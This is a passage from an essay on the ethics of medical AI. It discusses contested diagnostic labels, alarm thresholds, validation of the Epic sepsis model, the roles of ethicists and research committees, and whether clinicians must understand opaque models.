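Targets can be doubtful even when experts supply them. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that counts plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer. One diagnostic criterion is that abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, but specialists disagree about which borderline cells count. If developers settle each disagreement by majority vote, the model is trained as if the borderline cells were clear cases. A model that scores 94% on such data agrees with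 a particular group of specialists 94% of the time, which doesn't establish that it is right 94% of the time.

Gitau recommends keeping the specialists' disagreement in the data and letting the model refer unclear cells to a person. The essay reports no test of this, and a model that refers too many cells would save no work. Still, a patient near the 10% threshold would surely want the doctor to know that the count was uncertain.

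### When should the alarm sound?

Most systems calculate a score or probability, and someone has to choose the threshold at which clinicians should act. In 1975, the American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out a simple rule that shows what that choice involves.

Let *p* be the probability that the patient is ill, *H* the harm of treating someone who is well, and *M* the harm of missing someone who is ill. Treating the patient does needless harm only if the patient is well, so its expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*. Not treating does harm only if the patient is ill, so its expected harm is *p* × *M*. Treatment is the better choice when

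(1 − *p*) × *H* < *p* × *M*

which rearranges to

*p* > *H* ÷ (*H* + *M*)

If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, the threshold for treating is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Among 100 patients who each have a 5% chance of being ill, about 5 will be ill. Treating everyone gives 95 needless treatments, which do one unit of harm each. Treating no one misses 5 cases at 19 units each, which is also 95 units. If a missed case were four times as bad, the threshold would be 20%.

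The rule works only if the probabilities are accurate, so that about 5 in every 100 patients with a score of 5% are ill. By the same rule, a developer who supplies an alarm set at 5% has in effect decided that a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without thinking about it.

It is not obvious who should set the threshold. Developers know the model but don't know how busy the nurses are in a particular hospital or what its patients care about. Doctors understand the consequences better but have a reason to set it too low if people blame them more for missed cases than for needless tests. Patients bear most of the harm from both errors, so they have the best claim to a say.

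Allen and colleagues suggest ranking the possible outcomes as a reasonable person would, then adjusting the ranking after discussions with patients and the public. This suits an alarm for an emergency such as sepsis, where a hospital has to choose one setting in advance for people who may soon be too ill to express a view. It suits the thyroid tool less well, because some patients would accept a biopsy to rule out a small risk of cancer, while others would rather wait and have a second scan. There is time to ask them, so the tool could show the probability and leave the threshold to the patient and the endocrinologist.

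Even for sepsis, patients shouldn't set the ratio alone. A false alarm takes a nurse away from another patient, and nurses are more likely than patients to know how often that happens.

### The Epic sepsis model

Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so hospitals have good reason to want a warning when a patient may be developing it. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes.

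Developers often summarise such a model's performance with the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Epic's fact sheet gave AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* (Becker's Hospital Review).

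In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, about 7% of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert level within the range that Epic recommended, the model would have raised an alert in 18% of the stays, and only about 12% of those alerts would have been right. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

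Epic disputed the study, partly over how to define sepsis. Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and when. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but argued that its definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to patients. Both AUCs could therefore be correct, each for a different definition of sepsis.

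The other difference was that the Michigan researchers left out scores produced after a clinician had acted. The first model used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. Including those later scores could therefore give the model credit for predicting an infection the doctor already suspected.

The first model also did poorly outside Michigan, though results varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range of 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, so the model did worse than guessing in at least one test and as well as Epic had claimed in another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's other prediction tools also tended to do worse in real hospitals than in the company's own figures.

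Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the developers trained this version on Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on signs of infection and failing organs. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. But in August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

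The researchers compared the hospitals at the score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the model had no reliable score | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

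The second row shows why a hospital shouldn't copy another hospital's threshold. If the scores were accurate probabilities, an alarm set at 14 would imply a missed case is about six times as bad as a false alarm, while one set at 37 would imply it is less than twice as bad. A hospital that chooses its threshold only to catch 60% of cases is making that judgement without knowing it.

The last row is an example of poor determinability. The model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count result, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching about 42% of all patients with sepsis.

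The new target also has a weakness. Under the researchers' version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated would not count as a case, so missing that patient would not lower the model's score. Cost, billing codes and treatment orders have the same defect as targets because they record what the health system did for patients. They can therefore leave out the patients it neglected, whom an alarm should help most.

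An ethicist who reviewed the first model in 2018 could have raised most of this without advanced mathematics. The obvious questions were how Epic had defined sepsis, whether the alarm usually sounded before or after a doctor had begun treatment, and how many patients would have no reliable score. The ethicist would also have asked who would respond to each alarm, what work they would set aside to do so, and how bad the results would have to be before the hospital switched the model off. If nobody knew the answers, the hospital could have run the model for a few months with the alerts hidden from staff and compared its scores with what happened to the patients.

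This is much harder to do later. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions silently side by side, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care. The new version's alerts were live during the study and may have prompted some of the orders that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The rate of sepsis stayed about the same, which makes a large distortion less likely. The study was not designed to show whether the alerts save lives.

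### Evaluating the workflow

A sepsis alarm helps a patient only if someone responds to it. In *The Ethics of Integration*, an editorial in the *American Journal of Bioethics*, Yiadom argues that ethicists should therefore evaluate the whole workflow, including the staff, their tasks and the order of those tasks. For example, an accurate summary of a patient's history could still make care worse if it draws the doctor's attention away from something important.

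Yiadom thinks "human in the loop" is often a misleading description, since in many hospitals a human workflow has "AI in the loop". She would have hospitals check whether:

- staff understand the output
- the workflow allows them to review it properly
- it is clear who is accountable for what happens next
- staff are free to override the output
- someone uses the results to improve the system

The second sepsis model supports her argument well. If a hospital used each high score to call a nurse to the bedside, staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one case of sepsis that began within the next four hours. If it used the scores to put patients on a watchlist, staff would have to evaluate only 4 to 8 alerts for each case that began at any later point in the stay. The same scores could exhaust staff when used for bedside calls but might be quite practical for a watchlist.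 Wong and colleagues also found that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, though it would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The results of a workflow evaluation at one hospital may not apply to another, so each hospital has to do its own, and a small one may not have the staff. A developer could also blame any bad result on the way the hospital used the product. Hospitals still need separate evidence about the model itself. At Michigan, for instance, such evidence would show that reassigning nurses could not have made the first sepsis model detect the patients it missed.

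### When the system works well

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, a philosopher at a medical school, thinks that ethicists concentrate too much on failure. In *When Medical AI Works Well* (2026), an essay for the Hastings Center, she argues that some of the most important consequences will come from accurate systems that people trust.

Her main example is prediction. Suppose a system correctly tells a healthy woman that she has a raised risk of a disease she may never get. She becomes what de Melo-Martín calls a "patient-in-waiting", with extra tests, appointments and decisions. Once she and her doctor know about the risk, she may feel irresponsible if she declines monitoring, and the doctor may feel negligent for not offering it. She is less free to leave the matter alone, even though nobody has made an error.

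The essay gives no figures on how often this happens, and early warning is worth the burden for some diseases. The threshold rule can account for part of the problem if the hospital includes months of worry and follow-up in *H*, which raises the threshold. Counting only the physical harm of a needless biopsy sets *H* too low. But a hospital that uses the rule has already assumed that it should calculate the risk and report it. It could ask healthy people whether they want to know before it runs the prediction.

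De Melo-Martín also raises the problem from the thyroid case, that a doctor has to justify disagreeing with the tool but not agreeing with it. A more accurate tool would make this worse, because it is harder to justify disagreeing with a tool that is nearly always right, and the doctor would still need to disagree when it is wrong.

### Can principles settle a trade-off?

Critics of principles have a strong case here, because neither beneficence nor non-maleficence determines what the sepsis alarm's threshold should be. Beneficence favours a low threshold because it would catch more patients in time, while non-maleficence favours a higher one because false alarms lead to needless antibiotics and distract nurses.

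In *Ethical and social considerations of applying artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Ratti, Morrison and Jakab (2025) reviewed 164 recent papers and 20 earlier reviews. They conclude that appeals to general principles are uninformative for people building and introducing these tools, because the problems depend so much on the particular tool and setting. A review of publications can't directly show what practitioners find useful, but the sepsis model fits that conclusion, because "do no harm" would not have led anyone to ask about billing codes.

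One reply comes from discourse ethics, a theory associated with the German philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Jürgen Habermas. On this view, a rule is justified if everyone it affects could accept it in a free and open discussion decided by argument rather than rank. Lozano (2026), in *Discursive Ethics as a Normative Foundation*, applies the theory to clinical decision support. Psychologists have found that people judge an action by the person's character, the act itself and its consequences. Lozano argues that developers could learn from such findings, but that matching how people judge is not enough to make a system legitimate. Legitimacy also requires involving the people affected, being open with them and holding someone accountable.

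For the sepsis alarm, a hospital could ask former patients, nurses and doctors to agree on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. This at least settles who should set the ratio. But rank is likely to influence a real meeting, since a former patient may hesitate to contradict a senior doctor. The group may also still disagree when the hospital has to choose.

The other reply is to make the assessment more structured, as the Stanford and Oxford methods do. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework of this kind for finding, measuring and correcting bias, based on the practical problems of building a clinical model. Estimating the harms still takes judgement, but a structured assessment makes people write their estimates down, so a nurse who thinks the committee has underestimated the harm from false alarms can point to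 the number and dispute it.

The two replies work better together. Suppose the group cannot agree on a ratio, but everyone accepts that a missed case of sepsis is between 9 and 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold then lies between 5% and 10%. The hospital can run the model silently at both settings and count the alarms and the missed cases. If the results are nearly the same, the hospital can choose either setting without the group settling its disagreement. If they are very different, the group can resume the discussion knowing how many extra alarms the lower threshold produces for each additional case it catches.

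## Where do ethicists work, and what power do they have?

Ethicists examine clinical AI from five main positions, and in most of them they can only advise. For example, before hospitals bought Epic's first sepsis model, an ethicist could have asked the company how it defined sepsis. But someone would have had to give the ethicist the chance to ask, and Epic could have ignored the question.

| Position | What the ethicist sees | When | Can the ethicist stop the system? |
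|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | The data, the target and early results | From the planning stage, if the developers want one | Only by persuading the team |
| Research ethics committee | The plan for a study | Before the study begins | The committee can refuse the study, but not later use of the tool |
| Hospital AI governance committee | The maker's documents and any local tests | Before the hospital adopts the tool, and sometimes afterwards | The committee can, if the hospital has given it that authority |
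| Bedside consultation | One patient's case | When someone asks for help | No, but the ethicist can advise staff not to follow an output |
| Professional or public body | Whole types of system | Often after products are in use | No, but legislators and regulators may turn its advice into rules |

The research ethics committee has the firmest power, but it covers only studies, and a hospital can start using AI without running one.

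### Inside the development team

The bioethicist Stuart McLennan and colleagues have proposed "embedded ethics", in which an ethicist works alongside developers from the planning stage. The main attraction is that the ethicist can raise problems early. For example, an embedded ethicist could have questioned the use of cost as a substitute for medical need before anyone trained a system on it or used that system to select patients.

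Some AI developers would welcome help from ethicists. *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers* (Fantus, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports on two focus groups held in 2024 with 13 people who worked on medical AI at five American universities. The participants described having little structured training in ethics and learning about it from published papers, social media, mentors and journal reviewers. One had studied ethics at medical school but only began to think about it in machine learning when reviewers of a submitted manuscript raised it. Another said, "Everyone talks about model accuracy, but barely anyone mentions the ethical side of it." Participants wanted clearer guidelines, checklists, a bioethicist on the team, and someone on review boards who understands AI.

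A sample of thirteen academics, more than half of them graduate students or research assistants, provides little evidence about commercial developers. The participants wanted a bioethicist, but that doesn't show that one would improve the software. Fantus and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers reported having little authority to deal with harms and being under pressure to deliver quickly. An embedded ethicist would probably face the same pressure and have even less authority.

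### What research ethics committees miss

In July 2026 the World Health Organization (WHO) published *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, a long assessment of how well ordinary ethics review works for AI. One of its examples is a study of whether software could detect depression from teenagers' voices. The researchers planned to record 25 patients aged 13 to 18 at a psychiatric clinic, and a company would analyse the recordings.

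The committee asked who would own the resulting tool, who would have access to the recordings, and whether the algorithm might retain data that could identify a participant. WHO lists other questions the committee could have discussed, such as what evidence supported the idea, whether 25 people were enough, and how the researchers would ensure that such vulnerable patients gave proper consent.

The question of evidence was at least as important as the question of ownership. As WHO describes the plan, all 25 participants already had a diagnosis of depression or a related disorder. Without healthy participants, the study could not have shown how often the software would wrongly label a healthy teenager as depressed.

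WHO gives six reasons why ordinary review may be inadequate. Laws define reviewable research too vaguely and leave out some AI studies. Ethical guidance has not kept up with AI. Committees work in a way that doesn't suit AI research, and they lack the expertise, training and staff to assess it. Researchers do not yet apply ethical standards to their own studies, and funders, journals and regulators do not make up for that.

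Much of the trouble with how committees work comes from timing, because they review a plan before the study starts, while some risks of AI appear only during the study or once people use the result. Committees are supposed to check again at intervals, but often lack the resources. In New Zealand, a researcher whose project had a committee's approval removed the identifying details from a set of chest X-rays and shared the images with researchers worldwide. One of the projects that later used them showed that software could link X-rays from the same person. Anyone who held a named X-ray of a patient might therefore be able to find that patient in the supposedly anonymous set, a risk the original committee could hardly have foreseen.

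WHO's suggestions, which bind nobody, go well beyond the committees:

- Institutions should give committees more money, staff and training, and appoint members who know about AI. Committees could also include someone from a group the research affects.
- Governments should check that companies' internal review boards judge independently. A country with little AI research could set up one specialist committee or share one with its neighbours.
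- Researchers should get ethics training, involve clinicians early, test for errors before recruiting participants, and tell committees about unfavourable results.
- Funders could refuse money to researchers who have not completed training, and ask applicants to identify the risks of their work.
- Data access committees, which decide who may use a collection of health data, could check some studies that fall outside ordinary review.
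- Journals should publish only ethical, high-quality research, and build up a pool of reviewers able to assess it.
- The bodies that write international research guidelines should update them and say which AI studies need review.

WHO's expert group included several bioethicists, and their profession would have more work if institutions followed this advice. But WHO also warns that sending every AI study to ethics committees could overwhelm them. Many members are volunteers, and a committee with too many applications may treat review as a formality.

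### How a tool can avoid research review

Whether a project counts as research usually depends on its purpose. WHO's ethics committee, for example, covers the systematic collection or analysis of data "with the intent to generate new knowledge". A hospital that introduces a tool to improve its own care can call the project quality improvement, which usually needs no approval from a research ethics committee.

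Suppose a hospital gives the thyroid tool to half of its endocrinologists, chosen at random, and plans to publish a comparison of their biopsy rates. This is research, so a committee must approve it. A second hospital of the same size gives the tool to all its endocrinologists and looks at the biopsy figures a year later for its own information. This probably needs no approval, although it exposes about twice as many patients to the tool's false alarms. The second hospital will also learn less because it has no comparison group, so a hospital that wants to avoid paperwork has a reason to choose the worse study.

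WHO describes a similar gap in companies. A company may regard its tests of an experimental chatbot as product development and never consult a committee, or a committee may decide that the tests are quality control and outside its remit. WHO does not estimate how often this happens, but it describes a large supplier of electronic health records that had 60 clinical uses of AI in development in a single year. (WHO doesn't name the supplier, but its account of the supplier's earlier sepsis model matches Epic's.) WHO suggests that if nobody has examined such tools before release, liability law may be the only way left to discourage harmful practices.

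A study can also escape review if it uses health records stripped of identifying details, because American federal rules on research with human participants exclude such studies.

Sometimes two organisations share a project and neither gets independent approval for it. Facebook altered what people saw in their news feeds to find out whether this changed the emotions they expressed. The study did not use AI, but WHO cites it because AI studies can use social media data in the same way. Facebook said it had carried out an internal review. Cornell University decided that its researchers were only analysing existing data and so did not need its committee's review. No independent committee reviewed the manipulation of the feeds beforehand. Google's AI company DeepMind received identifiable patient records from Britain's National Health Service without the patients' explicit consent or a research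 ethics committee's approval. Both organisations claimed that consent was implied.

Hospitals constantly change their software and procedures, so it would be a mistake to treat every local improvement as research. A better rule would base scrutiny on the risk to patients instead of the intention to publish. WHO discusses sorting research proposals by risk, much as the EU's AI Act sorts AI systems, but does not prescribe it. If hospitals also sorted quality improvement projects by risk, the thyroid tool would get the same scrutiny at both.

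### On the hospital's committee

A hospital AI governance committee could fill much of this gap, because it can examine a tool whether or not anyone calls the project research. In its *Proposed Policy Positions*, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), a professional society for people who work with health data and software, says such oversight should settle which tools a hospital uses and where, who approves them, what evidence they need, and which trade-offs are acceptable.

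An ethicist is likely to be one member of the committee, alongside doctors, managers and technical staff. *Ethicists Expect Difficult Questions on AI Tools to Come Up During Consults* (Kusterbeck, 2025), an article for clinicians, gives an example of what an ethicist could contribute. Some hospitals now use AI to predict which patients are likely to die. Matthew DeCamp, who directs a research ethics programme in Colorado, asks whether everyone who can open the patient's record should see that score or only the palliative care team, a question that would remain even if the score were perfectly accurate.

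The committee can only stop tools it knows about. A supplier can add an AI feature to a record system the hospital already has, and a doctor can consult OpenEvidence without the hospital buying anything. A hospital that wants its committee to have real power should require staff and suppliers to report new tools, and should let the committee reject a tool before launch or switch it off afterwards.

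### At the bedside

An ethics consultant normally learns about a problem with AI only if a clinician, patient or relative asks for help. Benjamin Collins, a physician at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, and his colleagues looked for ethics consultations involving AI to analyse, but found no documented cases, even though their institutions use a fair number of AI systems. Ethicists have nonetheless written a lot about the subject. Ratti and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 1,028 publications on the ethical, legal and social implications of AI in healthcare in just one database, covering 1991 to 2020.

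Collins told Kusterbeck that moral problems with AI may be coming up at the bedside without reaching the ethicists. That seems at least as likely as AI rarely causing such problems. People usually call an ethicist when they disagree. An endocrinologist who orders a biopsy because of the thyroid tool's flag has no dispute with anyone, and the patient may not know the tool influenced the decision.

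Collins and his colleagues had no real cases, so they invented some. In one, an AI tool rates a patient as a high suicide risk and recommends holding them in psychiatric care. The patient's doctor disagrees. Hospital policy makes the doctor responsible for the decision, but the doctor worries about being liable if they don't follow the recommendation.

An ethicist could help this doctor separate the patient's interests from the legal worry, and could ask what the tool's warning was based on. The ethicist could not change the tool. If the tool overestimates suicide risk in hundreds of patients, an ethicist who sees only one of them is unlikely to notice, so ethics consultants need a way to report suspicions to the governance committee.

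Collins and his colleagues suggest that ethicists learn how to judge training data, how products are evaluated before the FDA clears or approves them, how their own hospital chooses its systems, and what current tools cannot do. Collins does not expect ethicists to become technical experts.

### Professional and public bodies

The World Medical Association (WMA) is an international federation of national medical associations. In a statement adopted in October 2025, it calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician reviews all AI outputs before they affect a patient's care and makes the final decision (WMA, 2025).

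AMIA argues that a clinician's check on an AI tool is not enough, because clinicians train in medicine rather than computing and have limited information during an appointment. It wants people with relevant expertise to have real influence over the tool's design, adoption, use and monitoring.

The WMA and AMIA both want institutions to govern their use of AI and keep monitoring it. The WMA also wants each system's ethical and health equity effects assessed before clinical use. It asks more of individual physicians than AMIA does, saying they should learn to use AI properly, stay able to do essential work without it, and accept final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. AMIA concentrates on what clinicians need from others, including standard labels that list a tool's proper uses and dangers, as drug labels do, and information about its training data. It also wants stricter oversight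 for riskier tools, and federal law in place of differing state rules.

AMIA's approach suits the thyroid tool better. An endocrinologist can override a single flag, but finding out how many flags are false would require the hospital's records. The WMA's position is also hard to apply consistently. In its statement, the WMA accepts that AI may perform some well-defined tasks independently, yet its physician-in-the-loop rule covers all outputs. It also places final responsibility on the physician but says legal liability should be shared in proportion to each party's role.

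The WMA takes a stronger position on pressure from employers. It opposes using data about clinicians to penalise them or set unrealistic quotas. That position would rule out the kind of target naviHealth allegedly set for its employees, at least for those who were clinicians.

Neither the WMA nor AMIA gives ethicists the power to stop a system. The WMA mentions ethics committees as one possible check on how hospitals handle data, but doesn't say who should carry out the ethical assessment before a system is used. AMIA's proposals never mention ethicists. Both organisations also depend on others to act. Even an official body may only be able to object, as Utah's licensing board did to the chatbot that renews prescriptions.

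Governments can give ethicists more direct access to policymakers. In the opinion piece *Medical AI*, Bortolotto and Stevens point out that federal bioethics commissions advised American governments from the 1970s to the 2010s, under presidents of both parties. Neither Donald Trump nor Joe Biden formally used one. They would like a new commission to examine medical AI, and think bioethicists should advise legislators directly if there is no commission. A commission could take on questions too large for any hospital, such as how far insurers may rely on algorithms, but it would only have the power to advise.

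### Criticisms of the role

One complaint is that this work has no agreed standard of competence. An ethicist skilled at helping families through decisions about life support may not know what an AUC is. Collins's answer, that ethicists need enough knowledge to discuss a system, is reasonable for bedside work. It is not enough for an ethicist on a development team, where the moral question may lie in a technical detail such as a billing code. WHO's preference for committees with mixed expertise is a better answer, though it works only if the members can understand one another.

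Critics also say that ethicists arrive too late, while WHO complains that research ethics committees review studies too early. Both can be right about the same review, because the developers may have chosen the target and the data before the committee sees the plan, and the harms of everyday use have not yet appeared. No single review can address both problems, but an embedded ethicist can help with the earlier choices, and monitoring after launch can find the later harms.

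Dependence on an employer is harder to fix. An ethicist on a company's payroll has a reason not to delay a product. WHO reports that many large technology companies have disbanded their AI ethics teams or made them a lower priority in recent years, and says that corporate review boards can be a poor substitute for independent ones. Hospital ethicists also depend on their employers, and a university's research ethics committee belongs to an institution that wants its researchers to win grants.

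Outsiders are usually said to be more independent but to see less. One possible compromise is the position of the Michigan researchers who tested the first Epic sepsis model. They had access to the patient data because their own university's hospital used the model, and they did not work for the company that sold it. A hospital ethicist is similarly independent of suppliers, but also needs some protection from the hospital, such as the right to take an objection directly to its board.

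The last criticism is that a company can use an ethicist as a seal of approval, ignoring the advice but still advertising that an ethicist was involved. Facebook's "internal review" of its experiment shows that such assurances may mean little. Defenders can fairly reply that bad advice and ignored advice are different problems, and that removing the ethicist would solve neither. But outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation listened unless it publishes the ethicist's objections and what it changed in response. For example, if an ethicist objected that nobody had tested the thyroid tool on local patients, the hospital could publish the objection with the results of the test, or its reasons for not testing.

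## Must the clinician understand the output, and must the patient be told?

A local test of the thyroid tool would show endocrinologists how often its flags are right. But if the tool is an opaque model, they still wouldn't know why it flagged a particular nodule. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters when the test results are good. The answer affects patients too, because a doctor who doesn't know why the tool flagged a nodule can't explain the flag to them.

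Suppose a surgeon has removed a woman's breast tumour. Her oncologist favours chemotherapy, thinking it would lower her ten-year risk of recurrence from 20% to 14%. An opaque model trained on past patients' records puts the reduction at one percentage point and recommends against chemotherapy. The oncologist tells her about the disagreement, and she asks why the model recommended against it.

### Three answers to "why?"

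She could be asking for any of three things. An explanation of the model describes how it produced the output, such as which entries in her record most affected the prediction. A reason for this patient is a fact that counts for or against chemotherapy in her case, such as a weak heart that the drugs could damage. Evidence of reliability shows how often the model has been right about similar patients.

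People often offer one kind of understanding in place of another. Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Automation complacency*, distinguish interpreting a recommended action, explaining why the tool recommended it, and describing how the tool reached it. A clinician could do all three and still not know how often the tool is right. Gitau similarly argues that images highlighting what a model responded to don't show the doctor how far to trust the result.

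### The case for relying on tests

One side in the dispute argues as follows:

1. A doctor may rely on a source of advice if there is good evidence that it is usually right about questions of this kind.
2. Tests can supply that evidence even if nobody knows how the source works.
3. So a doctor may rely on an opaque model that has done well in suitable tests.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch quote the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that opaque decisions are already common in medicine, because doctors often don't know how a disease develops or how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism. Explanations can also mislead. Surgeons once removed far more tissue than necessary from women with breast cancer because they had a plausible theory that this would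 prevent recurrence, and only clinical trials showed the theory was false.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop the argument into a theory they call computational reliabilism. Under this theory, a doctor is justified in believing a model's results if a reliable process produced them. Evidence of reliability can come from comparing the results with known answers and real data, checking that they don't depend on a quirk of the model, looking at the model's past successes and failures, and asking experts.

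Their formal definition is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that a reliable system's next results be more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable process that was right before by luck. A model that is right 60% of the time could meet that condition, so the oncologist would still need to know its actual error rate.

Durán and Jongsma also object to the usual remedy for opacity, which is a second program that shows what influenced the first. It might show, for example, that a skin cancer model responded to a mole's size, shape and colour. But the doctor has to trust the display, and the second program may be as hard to understand as the first. This is a good reason to test such programs but not to reject them, and Durán and Jongsma accept that they can add to the evidence of reliability.

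The argument works best for diagnosis, where a biopsy can usually show whether the thyroid tool was right. No comparable test can show whether the model was right about chemotherapy for this woman, because nobody can observe how she would have done with the other choice. The oncologist would need results from a randomised trial showing that women for whom the model predicted little benefit did gain little. If the developers tested only how well the model predicts recurrence, they have not tested its advice about treatment.

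Durán and Jongsma stress that even good evidence of reliability doesn't settle what to do. Two doctors can trust the same warning of sepsis in a premature baby and still disagree about whether to give antibiotics at once or wait for symptoms.

### The case for understanding

The other side starts from the patient:

1. A patient can make an informed choice only if she can learn why her doctor recommends one treatment over another.
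2. A doctor who relies on an opaque model doesn't know why it ranked the treatments as it did, and so can't tell her.
3. So a patient whose doctor relies on such a model can't make a fully informed choice.

In Bjerring and Busch's main example, a model gives a woman named Mary a 92% chance of developing an aggressive breast cancer. The model uses hundreds of variables, and no scientist can explain the pattern it has found. Mary's doctor can tell her that the model is very accurate but can't explain why her risk is so high. In a second version, the model ranks removing both breasts well above the treatment Mary prefers. The doctor can describe the side effects of each treatment but can't explain why one is so much more likely to work.

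The example depends on the strong assumptions that the model outperforms every human expert and that the doctor therefore has a duty, other things being equal, to follow it. Bjerring and Busch admit that the case is extreme, since many medical models are less opaque than Mary's.

Durán and Jongsma reply that the doctor needs to explain the treatments, not the algorithm. A doctor can discuss a ranked list of options, their risks and the patient's own values without knowing how the software produced the ranking. They argue that a system that offers only one option threatens autonomy whether or not it is opaque.

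This reply largely works in the chemotherapy case. The oncologist can tell the patient that, among 100 women like her, chemotherapy would prevent about six recurrences by one estimate and a single recurrence by the other. The patient can weigh both figures against months of side effects. The oncologist can also explain why six seems the better estimate.

But she still can't tell whether the model's low figure rests on something she could rebut. Perhaps past patients of her age gained little because many had no way to get to the hospital and stopped treatment early. If she has a daughter who will drive her, the prediction may not apply to her, and neither she nor the oncologist would know.

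Something similar happened with a real model, which rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospitals had usually sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment had kept more of them alive. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could safely go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger.

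A defender of opaque models can fairly say that the prediction was accurate for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different purpose. A test designed for that purpose would have exposed the problem. But someone has to suspect a problem before designing the right test, and seeing what a model relies on can raise that suspicion. Opaque models therefore make it harder to notice when an output is wrong for a particular patient, though they don't make informed choice impossible.

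Janhonen and colleagues take a stricter view. They argue that a tool is replacing the clinician's decision, whatever the vendor calls it, if no human could check the factors behind its recommendation in a reasonable time. That seems too strong, because the oncologist can't check the model's calculation but still disagrees with it, based on the tumour, the patient and published trials. Their description fits better when the clinician has no other evidence to use.

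### When the clinician and the model disagree

In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens examined this kind of conflict and asked how much weight a clinician should give to the algorithm's diagnosis. *The Deception of Certainty*, an article on the authority of physicians, quotes their definition of "peer disagreement" as a disagreement between two equally competent parties about a claim in their shared field. Two doctors who disagree can question each other until one of them finds a mistake, but a doctor who questions an opaque model gets the same output again.

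Human experts are opaque too, since a radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and be unable to say how. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, an article on how clinicians monitor their own thinking, accepts this but argues that a colleague, unlike a model, can be questioned and held accountable. An oncologist can phone the radiologist to ask whether she saw last year's scan, and the radiologist has to answer for any carelessness.

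One way to handle a disagreement is to combine the two estimates. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes a method that adds the clinician's and the algorithm's probabilities for each diagnosis and rescales the totals so that they sum to 100%. If the endocrinologist's estimate of the chance of thyroid cancer is 10% and the algorithm's is 70%, the result is 40%. This is simple, but it gives both estimates equal weight even if the clinician or the algorithm has a much better record.

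Track records help more. Suppose there are two possible answers to a question, the model is right about 90% of patients and doctors are right about 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in two situations:

model right, doctor wrong: 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%

doctor right, model wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%

So the doctor and the model disagree about 26 patients in 100. The model is right about 18 of them, or 69%, and the doctor is right about the other 8. If doctors and models tend to be wrong about the same patients, the doctor is right in an even smaller share of the disagreements.

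A doctor who always deferred to the model would be right 90% of the time, as often as the model alone. To do better, the doctor has to identify some of the 8 patients about whom the model is wrong. A general feeling of confidence isn't enough, because the doctor may have felt just as confident about the other 18. Relevant information that the model lacked helps much more. Bjerring and Busch cite a 2018 study of eye scans in which clinicians came considerably closer to the software's performance when they could also see patients' histories and notes.

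The oncologist therefore needs to know which information the model used. If the case for chemotherapy rests on the size of the tumour, and the model had that information, the model's better record is a good reason to reconsider. If the case rests on a laboratory result that arrived this morning and that the model did not have, the oncologist has much stronger grounds to override. A list of inputs, with any missing values marked, would let the oncologist tell these situations apart, and the FDA already recommends that makers of exempt decision support provide one.

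The oncologist should also find out how certain the output is. Gitau describes a model that gives a cell a 52% chance of being one type and a 48% chance of being another, but reports only the first. A doctor who chose the second type would barely be disagreeing with the model. Showing the percentages would help if they are accurate, but Gitau warns that modern image models tend to be overconfident.

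Each duty in the chemotherapy case requires something different:

| Duty | What it mainly requires | In this case |
|---|---|---|
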